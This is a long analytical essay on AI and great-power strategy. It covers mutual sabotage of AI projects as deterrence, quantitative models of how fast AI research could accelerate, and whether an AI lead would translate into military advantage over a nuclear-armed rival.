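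MAIM works through preventive action, whereas mutual assured destruction, which its name echoes, depends on each nuclear power being able to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The attacks would escalate in steps. A state would start with espionage, then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs or make its chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

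This depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable until late in their development. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states can't currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and that building them deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction. The paper recommends that states agree not to fortify data centres. Otherwise, the completion of a bunker could become a threshold, since rivals would want to strike before it was finished.

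Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of developing their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A seven-month lead would then amount to almost six years of progress at the old rate, so a rival that had tolerated such a lead before might no longer tolerate it.

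In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He sees a 70 percent chance that China expects near-total disempowerment. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold. However, the steps are not really independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

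### Whether the threat is believable

Critics doubt that states would carry out these attacks or that the attacks would achieve enough. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry.

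The victim might also deter the attack by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects sabotage to slow an AI project without ending it. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can restart from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. The critique also reports tabletop exercises in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects but never halted them.

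A delay might still be enough to save an agreement. If a state cheats with a six-month breakout time and its rival notices with three months left, a quick cyberattack that sets the project back by at least three months would leave time for the six-month response. But if that response also only delayed the project, the rival would have to keep attacking while the other side improved its defences.

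A related objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a state that reasons this way, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid the worst attacks. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would also have clearer evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue regardless if it expected such a strong response.

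This reply is a stronger argument for slowing a determined state than for stopping one. MIRI argues that a delay alone is unlikely to deter a state that thinks it could gain lasting dominance. To deter such a state, rivals would have to threaten its wider economy or armed forces, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

Protecting data centres would not deter every attack either. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, points out that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if the attacker has much to lose by trying. A cyberattack that risks little may be worth trying even if it will almost certainly fail.

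### What a rival can see

MAIM also requires states to know how close their rivals are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers argues that computing power, chips and data centres can be poor guides to progress, because new algorithms or more efficient use of data may matter as much. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a new model design that put China ahead. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

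One side may be able to detect cheating faster than the other. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. Suppose the United States needs six months to detect cheating, China needs two, and each needs another six to respond. China could then cheat successfully if its breakout time were less than 12 months, while the United States would need a breakout time of less than eight. An agreement that gave both a ten-month breakout time would protect China but not the United States.

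Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state must be able to detect a breach before it can credibly threaten to punish one. States could begin by using espionage to detect breaches, especially since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most labs as remarkably lax. But a spy who learns how far a rival has progressed may also learn how to catch up, so the rival has good reason to resist even spying that might reassure both sides.

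### The problem of choosing a moment

A state with good information must still decide when to act. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI develops in many small steps, and each may seem too small to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem. MIRI adds that AI's contribution to research will increase smoothly, so there may be no obvious point at which AI research becomes automated.

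Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. States could clarify their limits through talks and use minor sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

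The power grid is an imperfect comparison. The United States could wait until after an attack to decide whether it was serious enough to justify retaliation. Under MAIM, a state must decide before its rival's project has caused any harm, and if it waits for certainty, it may lose the ability to respond. Vague limits are more useful for threatening small acts of sabotage early than for threatening one large attack at the last moment.

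### Comparing possible thresholds

The best point to limit AI development should come early enough to leave time for a response, and rivals should be able to see when a state is approaching it. The table compares three possible points.

| Threshold | What the leader gains | What rivals might see |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Much faster progress | Large numbers of chips running AI researchers |
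| Offensive cyber capability | The ability to disable infrastructure and perhaps block attacks | Possibly nothing until someone uses it |
| Loss of secure nuclear retaliation | The ability to attack a nuclear power without facing a devastating reply | New sensors or missile defences, unless the leader relies on cyberattacks |

Automated AI research probably comes first, since it could help a state reach the others. How much warning it gives depends on takeoff speed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, but they report David Abecassis's objection that it could take days to weeks. If detection and response take nine months, rivals could wait for an 18-month recursion to begin and still stop it, but they would have to prevent a three-week recursion from starting.

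It would also be hard to limit automated research without limiting ordinary AI products because, as MIRI points out, a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. MIRI therefore proposes setting the limit at the manufacture of advanced chips, or at the concentration of enough computing power to train leading models. A state that cheated would then have much more left to do after its rivals noticed. However, everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

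Offensive cyber capability is harder to use as a limit, because a state could gain it without building anything new that rivals might notice. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they may greatly improve its abilities after training. The capability might also last, since *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that operators of power grids and water systems can take years to repair known flaws, although frequently updated software is less exposed. A cyber lead that left rivals' nuclear forces intact would still give a state much less power than one that could disable them.

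Losing secure nuclear retaliation would have the clearest effect on the odds of winning a war, but waiting until then to respond would be dangerous. Whether AI could cause this loss is disputed. Fearon notes in a chapter for Perry World House that engineering and production take time, so rivals might see new military systems before they were ready. A government also couldn't rehearse a disarming strike against a real opponent, and might not trust its ability to carry one out. But Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs matter more for stability than the actual threshold. A state that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain this ability could still attack.

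### One large threshold or several small ones

Mazarr thinks that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. A state might lead in software while its discoveries in biology still need years of testing. No single breakthrough would give it complete dominance, so rivals would have less reason to attack. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden change might still behave dangerously.

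In bargaining theory, agreements survive small jumps in power more easily than large ones, but the time between jumps also matters. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps, and its rivals need nine months to detect and respond to each. If the steps are a year apart, the rivals can adjust to each one before the next. If the steps are a month apart, all four happen before the rivals can respond to the first, so they are effectively one large jump.

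More thresholds also mean more chances for a mistake. If each of four small thresholds carried an independent 5 percent risk of war, the total risk would be about 19 percent, higher than that of one large threshold with a 15 percent risk. Several small thresholds are safer than one large one only if the risk at each is low enough to make up for their number.

States could also try to make each threshold matter less. Mazarr suggests combining promises not to attack each other's AI projects with better protection for data centres and public infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue that the United States should protect its AI industry and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of AI progress. If a state expects to withstand its rival's next advance, it has less reason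 to attack beforehand. But these proposals conflict with MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. A state could also be in particular danger while its new defences are only half built.

### Whether a blurred threshold calms rivals

Uncertainty can restrain a state that does not know how far it can go before its rival responds. If the limit might be 50,000 or 100,000 chips, a cautious government may stay below 50,000. Hendrycks and Khoja's examples of useful ambiguity are of this kind.

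A state that does not know how close its rival is to a decisive lead may instead act early. Suppose it needs six months to stop a rival's project. If it knows that the rival will gain a decisive lead in 14 months, it can safely wait eight months. If it knows only that this will happen in 8 to 20 months, with every date equally likely, it can safely wait just two. If it waits five months, it has a 25 percent chance of acting too late, and if it waits eight, a 50 percent chance. These risks would halve if there were an even chance that the rival would never gain the lead. AI Frontiers warns that this fear could spread, because a state that expects its nervous rival to attack has a reason to attack first.

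Kreps argues that faster AI progress could shorten the dangerous period of ambiguity, provided governments could track that progress through published tests and estimates of computing power. In another chapter of the same collection, Miles Brundage sees speed as dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security. Faster progress also shortens breakout times. If the pace doubled, a twelve-month breakout would take six months, and governments would have to cut their detection and response time from nine months to less than six to keep the agreement safe.

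## What quantitative takeoff models predict

Whether a power shift breaks an agreement depends on its size and speed, both of which the calculations so far have assumed. Takeoff models estimate how quickly AI would improve once AI systems did most of the work of improving it. They predict research progress or economic growth, but none gives the probability of winning a conflict, so they can replace only part of those assumptions.

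### Models that start from computing power

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was an early formal model of takeoff. It tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the cognitive tasks that people now do. This raises economic output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows even faster. The main unknown is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of these tasks than to do a fifth of them. Davidson's central estimate was that going from a fifth to all of them would take about three years.

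GATE, a 2025 model of the whole economy from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a similar loop. Investors divide output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and AI research. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and automation raises the output available for the next round of investment. Expanding quickly is expensive, and tasks that only people can do hold back growth. GATE is therefore better suited to studying growth and investment than a sudden lead by one laboratory.

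### The returns parameter

Both models include the time it takes to make chips. A software intelligence explosion would not have to wait for new chips, because AI systems would speed up AI progress by improving algorithms, data and training methods on existing ones. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome the fact that ideas get harder to find.

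The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress can accelerate without more chips.

To see why, suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With r = 1.5, doubling cumulative effort makes the software 2.8 times as efficient, so the workforce grows to 2.8 times its size. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work but takes only 71 percent as long. With r = 0.7, the workforce grows to just 1.6 times its size, so the next doubling takes 23 percent longer and progress slows.

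Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this approach to estimate how fast progress could become. Their 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their model, software efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the research workforce, λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns parameter is λ/β. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

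Averaging published estimates for three subfields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and changing λ.

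| Returns parameter (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | never |
| 1.0 | 100% | never |
| 1.1 | 93% | about 5 years |
| 1.2 | 87% | about 31 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | about 17 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | about 9 months |

The central estimates for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, which suggests that progress would accelerate. But the 90 percent intervals for two of them extend below 1, where progress would fade, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

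The estimates may also overstate r, because computing power grew rapidly in the years they cover and some of the progress attributed to research may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues also mention errors in the other direction, since most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. The count of researchers is crude as well, because it relies on how many people publish papers in each subfield.

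Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combine guesses about r, the initial speed-up and those limits. They give about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. In a reply to readers, Davidson called the estimates of the limits especially speculative and accepted that a wider range would be reasonable, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

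### Is the loop already strong enough?

The calculation by Chan and colleagues begins when AI has taken over all AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do some of the work. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no increase in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. This requires that

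return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so the return is about 1.

AI ability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The index's past relationship with computing power suggests a value of about 6.5 for the last term. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least about 15 percent (1/6.5).

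Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than a model the company released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

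Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. By one estimate they cite, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But research effort has probably grown faster recently as companies run more AI researchers, which would raise the threshold again.

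An average over 16 points could also hide a much larger effect in the latest few. In a research note, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and employs two of the authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The result is better evidence that an explosion has not already begun than that one could not begin soon. A government that relied on it to postpone negotiations would be taking a considerable risk.

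### The dispute over computing power

Even a large number of AI researchers may achieve little if they have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimate how well extra researchers can substitute for computing power. In their baseline model the two are good substitutes, so software progress could accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. Their alternative model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. It shows almost no substitution, so adding researchers without adding chips would achieve very little.

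Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If a test that needs 1,000 chips today needs only 100 after a software improvement, the same data centre can run ten times as many tests. But Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't help if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest systems. The same improvement would let developers train a system that is effectively ten times larger, so a useful test would also have to be ten times larger.

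The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Developers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI researchers might get better at this. But the benefits of some methods appear only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is computing power. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until computing power increases. They also suggest a more hopeful reading of the evidence, that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them.

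A strong compute bottleneck would help an agreement hold. Software progress could not run far ahead of the supply of chips, which inspectors can count, so a limit on chips would slow a state that cheats more than the earlier breakout calculations imply. But if researchers can do without large experiments, the same limit might hardly slow that state.

### Delays that computers cannot remove

Tasks that only people can do would also limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that research capacity stays below a fixed ceiling while any such tasks remain, however much computing power a laboratory adds. With L human researchers, the ceiling is

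L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ, which is below 1 here, measures how easily more work on one task can replace work on another. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is four times what the human staff could do alone when AI can do half the tasks. At 90 percent it is 100 times, and at 99 percent it is 10,000 times.

Steady automation can thus lead to a sudden acceleration. As AI went from doing 90 percent of research tasks to doing 99 percent, the ceiling would rise a hundredfold, perhaps after years in which the tasks left to humans had kept progress modest. A rival that judged the danger by recent growth could be badly surprised.

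Time may be a harder limit on growth. In the central calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of software efficiency takes about 16 days, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 19 months, which they acknowledge is impossible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this kind of growth requires the time to go once around the feedback loop (the generation time) to shrink rapidly towards zero. He also identifies a kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

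Large training runs now often take three months or more. If no doubling could take less than three months, progress would never exceed 1.5 times today's pace. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, by making training more efficient, or by getting a larger improvement from each generation. Nobody has published direct evidence on how much these methods could speed up progress.

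### Forecasts that change within months

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to estimate when these stages will happen. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI first automates coding, then research taste (judging which experiments are worth running), and then possibly drives an intelligence explosion. Progress in the last stage accelerates only if research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

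This model predicted that full automation of coding would arrive three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed smaller gains from partial automation. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved its forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, changed his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

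In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the group's timelines slightly again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

These revisions are a problem for negotiators. Two governments might sign a five-year agreement because both expect automated research to arrive after it expires, but a year later one of them might expect it within months. The declining state could reconsider the agreement because of the new forecast alone, even if the AI systems had not changed. Because forecasts can change this much, negotiators have a reason to tie a review to signs of automated research instead of a fixed date.

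### How speed enlarges a lead

If both sides have been advancing at ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead is worth 30 months of ordinary progress.

The gap is smaller if the pace has only just reached that level. In the central calculation by Chan and colleagues, the efficiency of the leader's software has doubled about 8.5 times by the time its progress is ten times faster. A rival on the same path three months behind has had about five doublings, so the leader's software is about 11 times as efficient. At today's rate, the extra 3.5 doublings would take about 16 months.

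For a slower scenario, Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 METR forecasting exercise on whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20 percent, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave it 8 percent. At triple the pace, a three-month lead is worth nine months of ordinary progress. The table also shows a seven-month lead, the American advantage that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumed.

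| Pace of progress | Gap from a three-month lead | Gap from a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 3 months | 7 months |
| Three times today's pace throughout | 9 months | 21 months |
| Central estimate by Chan and colleagues, when the pace reaches tenfold | about 16 months | about 26 months |
| Ten times today's pace throughout | 30 months | 70 months |

The gaps are in months of ordinary progress, and the calendar lead is the same in every row. A rival that stays on the same path reaches the leader's present level three or seven months later, however fast both are moving. A fast takeoff makes lock-in easier because it gives the leader a larger advantage, even if the leader has no more time to use it.

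Speed also gives rivals less warning. Suppose they need nine months to detect and stop a breach, and the leader is on the 17-month path. To finish before the leader is progressing ten times as fast as today, they must start by month eight, when it is progressing only about 1.7 times as fast. Rivals might mistake that increase for an unusually good year.

### What narrows or widens the gap

The calculation assumes that the rival has the same resources as the leader and develops everything independently. If the rival instead steals the leader's newest model and needs a month to get it running, it is one month behind. At ten times the normal pace, the leader makes ten months of ordinary progress in that month, so a single theft helps only briefly. But a stolen model that can do AI research could also speed up the thief's own work, which stolen designs for a conventional weapon would not do.

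Imitation works more slowly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download lag the best private ones by four months. That gap is modest at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Imitation could also become harder, because companies use their newest systems internally first, and a developer in the middle of an intelligence explosion might not release them at all.

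Rivals may also share suppliers. If a chipmaker uses AI to design a better chip, it can sell the chip to both sides, and both benefit, unless a government blocks the sale. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish an intelligence explosion in software alone from those that also involve better chip technology or the entire process of making chips. They expect the software-only kind to concentrate power in one country or company. One that involved the whole chip industry would spread power more widely, because it would depend on many firms and countries. It might start more gradually but could still become very fast.

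Diminishing returns alone can close the gap between a leader and its rival. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. Once the leader's robots have picked every apple they can reach, a rival three months behind will pick the same ones and close the gap in about three months. But if the leader stalls only briefly, it may reach the higher branches before its rival catches up.

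Unequal computing power works in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers if AI systems that capable cost about as much to run as today's. A rival with half the chips could run half as many. With λ at 1.40, the formula gives the rival about 38 percent of the leader's speed when their software is equally good. Even if the two started level, the rival would fall further behind each month. The 38 percent figure probably overstates the rival's disadvantage, since larger groups of researchers usually duplicate more of each other's work. Still, a chip shortage could matter more than a few months' delay.

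### From research progress to power

None of these gaps can be used directly in the bargaining conditions, which depend on how much a state's chance of winning a war changes. Sixteen months of additional research progress might raise that chance by 2 percentage points or by 40. In the running example, a bargain between patient states is sure to break only if the change exceeds 25 percentage points.

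Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that this prospect could lead rivals to act pre-emptively. They support this argument with reasons and examples, not with calculations from their model. They also acknowledge that technology might spread, or that AI might help defenders more than attackers.

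AI research could accelerate while progress in other fields stays ordinary. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, a narrow acceleration in easily checked work such as programming and mathematics is more likely than a broad one. A narrow acceleration might give a state a large advantage in cyberattacks, which depend mostly on software, but little advantage in tracking submarines or building missile defences, which also require sensors, factories and tests.

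## Whether an AI lead becomes state power

A lead in AI research changes a bargain between states only after several further steps, during which the lead can grow or disappear. Companies or governments have to deploy the models. Factories and armed forces then have to adopt them, and the result has to raise the leading state's chance of winning a war or make it easier for that state to coerce a rival.

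*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) separates the race to build AGI from the races to gain military benefits from it and to adopt it across the economy. A country can win one race and lose another. Suppose the leader builds a new model seven months before its rival, but its armed forces need three years to turn the model into a working weapon and the rival's need two. The rival will have the weapon five months earlier.

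Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, thinks Chinese leaders might choose to let American companies reach AGI first, collect the results through espionage and try to make better use of them. Attacking American AI projects would then undermine that plan. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private laboratory.

### The case for a decisive advantage

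Delaney judged in 2025 that if only one state developed superintelligence, it would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. That state might outgrow the rest of the world, invent weapons that nobody could counter, or undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He gave no calculation for this estimate, and it may not apply if a rival develops superintelligence three months after the leader.

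Pulling far ahead of a rival takes time even when growth is extraordinary. If two economies start out equal, and one grows by 30 percent a year and the other by 3 percent, the first will be about three times as large after five years and ten times as large after ten. The slower country would have years of warning and could respond while the gap was still small.

New weapons might change the balance sooner. Mueller lists capabilities that advocates have claimed for AGI, including cyber and military power that other states can't defend against, defences that could stop a large nuclear attack, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. For nuclear powers, the most important question is whether AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence nearly perfect.

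An AI lead may give a project a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff. In *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo supposed that AI progress would resemble the industrial revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Thirty years of industrial progress would then take between about four months and three years. A project with a lead of that length would be as far ahead as a country that had industrialised thirty years before its neighbours, even if progress was continuous and many projects contributed to it.

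This argument depends on the leader keeping its methods secret, since a rival that copied them would not stay the equivalent of thirty years of industrial progress behind. The comparison also leaves out nuclear weapons. A country that industrialised late had no way to destroy its enemy's cities, but China and the United States can each destroy the other's with decades-old technology.

### How slowly technology spreads

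Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout their economy than by inventing it or dominating the industry that makes it. He argues that the United States overtook Britain largely because it trained more engineers who could apply new machine methods in many industries. If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best model could still fall behind one with more people and firms able to use the technology.

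In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades because organisations change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, since their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it.

Fearon applies similar reasoning to armed forces. An AGI might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but someone would still have to build the factories, and the military would have to make thousands of decisions before it could use the drones well. The people involved would want different things and hide some of what they knew, and a better design can't fix that. He suspects that the largest military gain would go to the country that used AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient. Whether a country could do so would depend more on its government and society than on the AGI.

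AI might shorten some of these delays by doing the engineering itself. The bigger weakness in the argument is that a decisive advantage may not require adopting AI across the economy. A small organisation could carry out a cyberattack with software and computers it already had. Fearon allows that a state could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least briefly, if its AGI removed every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's command systems, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides could penetrate each other's networks, he thinks this might slightly favour peace, because neither could trust its own systems to work in a complex attack.

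The slow diffusion of AI is a good reason to doubt that one country's economy will suddenly outgrow another's, but a weaker reason to dismiss a sudden advantage in cyberspace. Whether such an advantage would be decisive depends on how it could affect nuclear forces.

### Why nuclear weapons might outlast AGI

In his chapter for Perry World House, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", Fearon argues that a lead in AGI would give a state little new ability to conquer or coerce a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat its enemy's army to threaten the enemy's population, but a nuclear power can destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing.

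He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If the United States can't turn an advantage that large into control of North Korea, economic growth from AGI may not give it control of China either.

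To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. If there were 100 targets and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. If AI raised the figure for each target to 99.9 percent, the overall chance would be about 90 percent. Better technology could therefore matter a great deal, but the attacker would still face about a one in ten chance of retaliation and could not confirm that estimate through rehearsal.

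The defender could also make the problem harder. Fearon's suggestions include:

- adding decoys and choosing routes or targets by coin flips, which no AI could predict
- disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks
- moving missile submarines into lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal
- hiding nuclear weapons in the sea, in space or in the attacker's own country.

A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Missile defences would have to intercept hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, and they couldn't stop a bomb smuggled in by sea. Russia has already designed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly to get around American missile defences.

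Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and mutual assured destruction. They stressed that submarines and mobile missiles would be hard to track and destroy, even with much better AI.

Fearon accepts that AGI could change military power. An early lead could help a state seize territory that a nuclear rival did not consider vital, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could themselves be dangerous, especially if a state programmed missiles to need no further contact after launch. Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he considers this fanciful and thinks it would create much larger problems than nuclear vulnerability.

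Rendall and colleagues object to how Fearon sets limits on superintelligence. Fearon doubts the value of trying to define something people can't currently conceive of. They reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and that viruses were once hard to imagine too. They cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's remark that an artificial superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods. They suggest that humans guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them.

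That is a fair objection to claiming certainty, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike is likely. Timing is a more specific problem for Fearon's argument. Submarines can disperse and bombers can take off quickly, but new kinds of delivery system take years to build. If the leader needed only months to weaken its rival's existing forces, the new systems might arrive too late. But the leader would also need factories and sensors, so fast research would not necessarily give it a usable strike in time.

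### What would make leaders attack

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when such a lead, or the fear of one, would cause a war. They conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms.

One of the four variables in the RAND framework, as the newsletter Import AI quotes it from the later version of the paper, is the expected shift in the balance of power. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders may fail to see such a shift coming. IAPS notes that doubt that scaling up today's language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States.

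How well an attack would work is a separate variable, because a state can fear a rival without being able to stop it. Mueller points out that an attacker could target chip factories, power supplies, data centres, models or researchers. This range of targets makes complete protection difficult, but it also means that destroying one might not end the programme.

The third variable is how much an attacker stands to lose, which depends greatly on the method. A covert cyberattack risks far less than a missile strike on a nuclear power, so a strong motive to act need not lead to open war.

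Finally, leaders consider whether conflict is inevitable, either because the rival will attack or because it will make excessive demands. Similarly, in Powell's model of appeasement, the declining state does not know whether its rival's aims are limited.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack* and its later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, both judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The bargaining model offers a possible reason. Suppose that a war between two equal, patient states would destroy 40 percent of the pie today. If only one of them had AGI, it would have a 90 percent chance of winning, and the war would destroy only 10 percent.

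| | State trying to prevent a monopoly | State trying to preserve its monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting now | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Most it can keep if it waits and the feared change happens | 0.19 | 0.70 |
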